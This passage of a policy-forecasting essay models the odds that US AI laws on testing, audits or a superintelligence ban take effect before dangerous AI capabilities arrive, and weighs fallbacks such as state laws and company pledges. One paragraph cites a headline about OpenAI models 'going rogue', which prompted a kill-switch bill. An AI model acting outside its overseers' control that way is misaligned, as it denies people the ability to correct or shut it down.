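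One objection is that clumsy advocacy can turn a neutral subject into a partisan one. Some campaigners think this happened when safety groups backed President Biden's executive order on AI. Timing is another problem. In May 2025 the Center for AI Policy's director estimated that a bill with massive support might start to change companies' behavior by October 2027. If advocates first needed three years to build a mass movement, the date would slip to about 2030. On this schedule, new advocacy would be too slow for people who expect superintelligence in 2028, who often say the same about research.

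### The race between a law and a dangerous capability

A simple model gives the chance that a law comes before a dangerous capability. Let *h*_L be the hazard rate of the law and *h*_A the hazard rate of the capability. If both are constant and independent, the chance that neither has happened by time *t* is exp(−(*h*_L + *h*_A)*t*). The chance that the law then arrives in the next short interval *dt* is *h*_L *dt*. Adding up all the intervals gives:

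P(law first) = ∫ *h*_L exp(−(*h*_L + *h*_A)*t*) *dt* = *h*_L / (*h*_L + *h*_A)

In the earlier example that combined ordinary lawmaking with shocks, the law had a hazard of 0.15 a year. With that hazard, if the capability has a hazard of 0.10 a year, which puts its median arrival about seven years away, the law has a 60% chance of coming first (0.15 / 0.25). If the capability's median arrival is only two years away, its hazard is ln 2 / 2, or about 0.35 a year, and the law's chance falls to 30%.

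The table also includes a hazard of 0.06, the earlier example for an ambitious AI measure.

| Median arrival of the capability | Hazard a year | Any binding law first (0.15) | Ambitious law first (0.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years (close to Kokotajlo's forecast) | 0.35 | 30% | 15% |
| 4 years (close to Larsen's) | 0.17 | 46% | 26% |
| 7 years | 0.10 | 60% | 38% |
| 20 years | 0.035 | 81% | 63% |

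Disagreements about AI therefore matter as much as disagreements about Congress. An insider who knows every senator's position still can't say whether the capability is two years away or 20. Even one expert's forecast can shift by years. Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when he began writing his previous scenario, 2030 in late 2025 and about 2028 by August 2026.

Constant hazards are unrealistic, but assuming them makes less difference than it might seem. If the capability arrived exactly two years from now, the chance of a law by then would be 1 − exp(−0.15 × 2), or 26%, close to the 30% in the table.

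The choice of which law to forecast matters more. Almost any statute could pass in time, including one that does nothing about the danger. In *AI 2040*, the transparency law of 2027 comes three years before superintelligence was due, yet Kokotajlo says it "doesn't really change the situation". A planner should use the hazard of the weakest law that would make the plan work.

### When AI progress brings the law closer

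The two events are not really independent, because more capable AI also causes more alarming incidents. *Lawmakers push AI kill switch after OpenAI models go rogue*, from Rep. Lieu's office, describes how members of Congress responded to one such incident by proposing a law to let the government shut down dangerous systems.

The model can allow for this. In the earlier example, shocks came every two years on average and one in five led to a law. If the capability's hazard is 0.10, an average of about five shocks will come before the capability arrives. Faster progress might bring the same five shocks in less time. If the capability's median arrival were two years away, there would be about 1.7 shocks a year, and the law's hazard would be 0.05 + 1.7 × 0.2, or about 0.40. The law would then have a 53% chance of coming first, up from 30%.

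That is probably too hopeful. Committees and floor debates won't speed up even if AI does. If a law takes 240 days to pass after a shock, as it did after Enron's bankruptcy, the dangerous capability can arrive in the meantime, and the 53% falls to 44%. Congress might also respond to a smaller share of shocks when they come quickly. If only one in ten led to a law, the 53% would fall to 39% even with no delay. The first shock big enough to make Congress act could also be the disaster the law was meant to prevent.

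### From signature to enforcement

A law can pass by the date a plan needs and still take effect too late. The TAKE IT DOWN Act's removal duty, a fairly simple one, began a year after the president signed the law. The Corporate Transparency Act became law on January 1, 2021, but companies did not have to start reporting their owners until January 1, 2024. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted American companies.

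A law requiring tests of advanced models might need a new office, technical staff and detailed rules. The 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks gave the responsible agency two years to propose rules and another 18 months to finish them. The agency missed the second deadline, in October 2025.

If the law's duties start *d* years after enactment, the chance that they start before the capability arrives is the chance that the law is enacted first, multiplied by exp(−*h*_A*d*). The next table adds the complications one at a time.

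| Assumption | Median 7 years away | Median 2 years away |
|---|---|---|
| Law and capability are independent | 60% | 30% |
| Faster AI progress also brings shocks faster | 60% | 53% |
| Congress needs 240 days after a shock | 57% | 44% |
| Duties start 1 year after signature | 52% | 31% |
| Duties start 3 years after signature | 43% | 15% |

When AI progress is fast, a three-year delay halves the chance of success compared with a one-year delay. Advocates could therefore gain a lot by asking for some duties, such as reporting incidents, to apply at once while an agency writes the harder rules.

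*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Sanders and Casar, goes further. It would pause advanced AI development until a new regulator is running and has clear rules. Any delay in setting up the regulator would then hold back the companies, rather than leave the public waiting for protection as it does under most laws. But the companies would also have much more reason to fight the bill, and the lower chance of passing a law may outweigh the time saved.

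### When a better forecast changes the decision

Suppose a foundation is choosing between two projects. The first would train auditors for a federal testing program, and is worth 100 points if a law requiring outside tests passes by the end of 2028 and nothing otherwise. The second would help states and companies run their own tests, and is worth 30 points whether or not the law passes. If *p* is the chance that the law passes by then, the first project has an expected value of 100*p*, so the foundation should choose it only if *p* is above 30%.

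The earlier examples gave a 26% chance of a binding law within two years and an 11% chance of an ambitious one. Testing is an ambitious measure, so the 11% figure applies and the hedge looks better. The foundation would make the same choice if the true figure were 8% or 18%, so it doesn't need a more precise estimate.

A better forecast is valuable only if it might move the estimate across the threshold. Suppose the foundation's estimate is 20%, and it could pay for a panel of insiders. It thinks the panel has a one-third chance of raising the estimate to 40% and a two-thirds chance of lowering it to 10%. At 40%, the foundation would switch to the first project and gain 10 points on average, so the panel is worth one-third of 10, or about 3.3 points, before its cost. If the panel could never raise the estimate above 28%, it would be worth nothing for this decision.

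The threshold depends on the payoffs, which may be as uncertain as the forecast. If the hedge is worth only 10 points, the first project is better at any probability above 10%. Splitting the money may be better than choosing one project, especially if the first few auditors are much more useful than the last few.

Campaigners need a different calculation because they are trying to change the probability that a law passes. Their donors need to know how much a campaign would change that probability, which insiders can estimate only roughly. Raising the chance of a ban from 1% to 3% might be worth the cost even though the ban will almost certainly fail, while campaigning for a bill that already has a 90% chance of passing might add nothing.

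### Fallback routes

State laws are the main fallback for people who think Congress will be late. States can act without the president's signature, and California has already passed rules for AI evaluators. But the Justice Department task force that Trump created in December 2025 can challenge state laws in court, and Congress could override them. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* described an attempt to override them through the defense bill as unlikely to succeed, but predicted that the issue would keep returning.

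Preemption is a particular problem for hedges that rely on state rules, because a weak federal law could cancel those rules. In the foundation's case, suppose there is a 10% chance that Congress overrides the states without requiring tests, which would make the hedge worthless. The hedge is still useful, but its average value falls from 30 points to 27, and the threshold falls to 27%.

Executive action is faster than legislation. The White House's SI Force told leading developers to hire outside auditors within weeks, while a new law might take years to have the same effect. But a president can drop such a demand just as quickly, and companies may challenge it if no statute supports it.

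Company commitments can start immediately and may be the only safeguard available in the next few months. But a company can break its promise when a competitor pulls ahead. In 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to research on controlling superintelligence, but it reportedly did not keep the promise. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, called the status quo "insufficient" because expertise in advanced AI remained concentrated in a handful of companies and the government was "playing catch-up".

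These routes can fail together, because the same administration can veto a federal bill, sue the states and stop asking companies for audits. A planner who treats the routes as independent will underestimate the risk of losing all of them. It makes sense to have at least one fallback that doesn't depend on the White House, such as an insurer or a large customer that requires outside tests.

### The danger of "not before 2029"

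The forecast that Congress won't pass an ambitious AI measure before 2029 is easy to defend, because Trump can veto one until January 20 of that year. But if enough people believe it, donors may stop funding advocates and staff may put off drafting bills. Hammond worried about this in 2023. Something similar may have happened to the Center for AI Policy, since some of the funders that turned it down said politics no longer seemed an effective way to make AI safer.

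Suppose a law has a 15% chance of passing by the end of 2028 if supporters keep preparing and a 4% chance if they give up, and that they give up whenever the published forecast is below 10%. Then either 15% or 4% would be an accurate forecast if published, and checking it against events could not show that the forecaster had helped to cause the result.

The effect is probably smaller in practice. Forecasts don't determine whether a bill is vetoed, and many advocates keep working on bills with poor odds. An overly hopeful forecast can also do harm by persuading planners to neglect state laws and other fallbacks. Forecasters shouldn't inflate the odds to encourage people, because planners would soon learn to ignore their forecasts.

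Forecasters should preferably publish two probabilities, one assuming supporters keep preparing and one assuming they stop. The difference shows donors what the preparation might achieve. Forecasters should also say which obstacle makes an early law unlikely. If the obstacle is the president's veto, supporters can still use 2027 and 2028 to agree on a text, test auditing methods and work out which duties could start immediately. A law signed in the spring of 2029 might then take effect within months, whereas a bill started from scratch that January could still be in committee.
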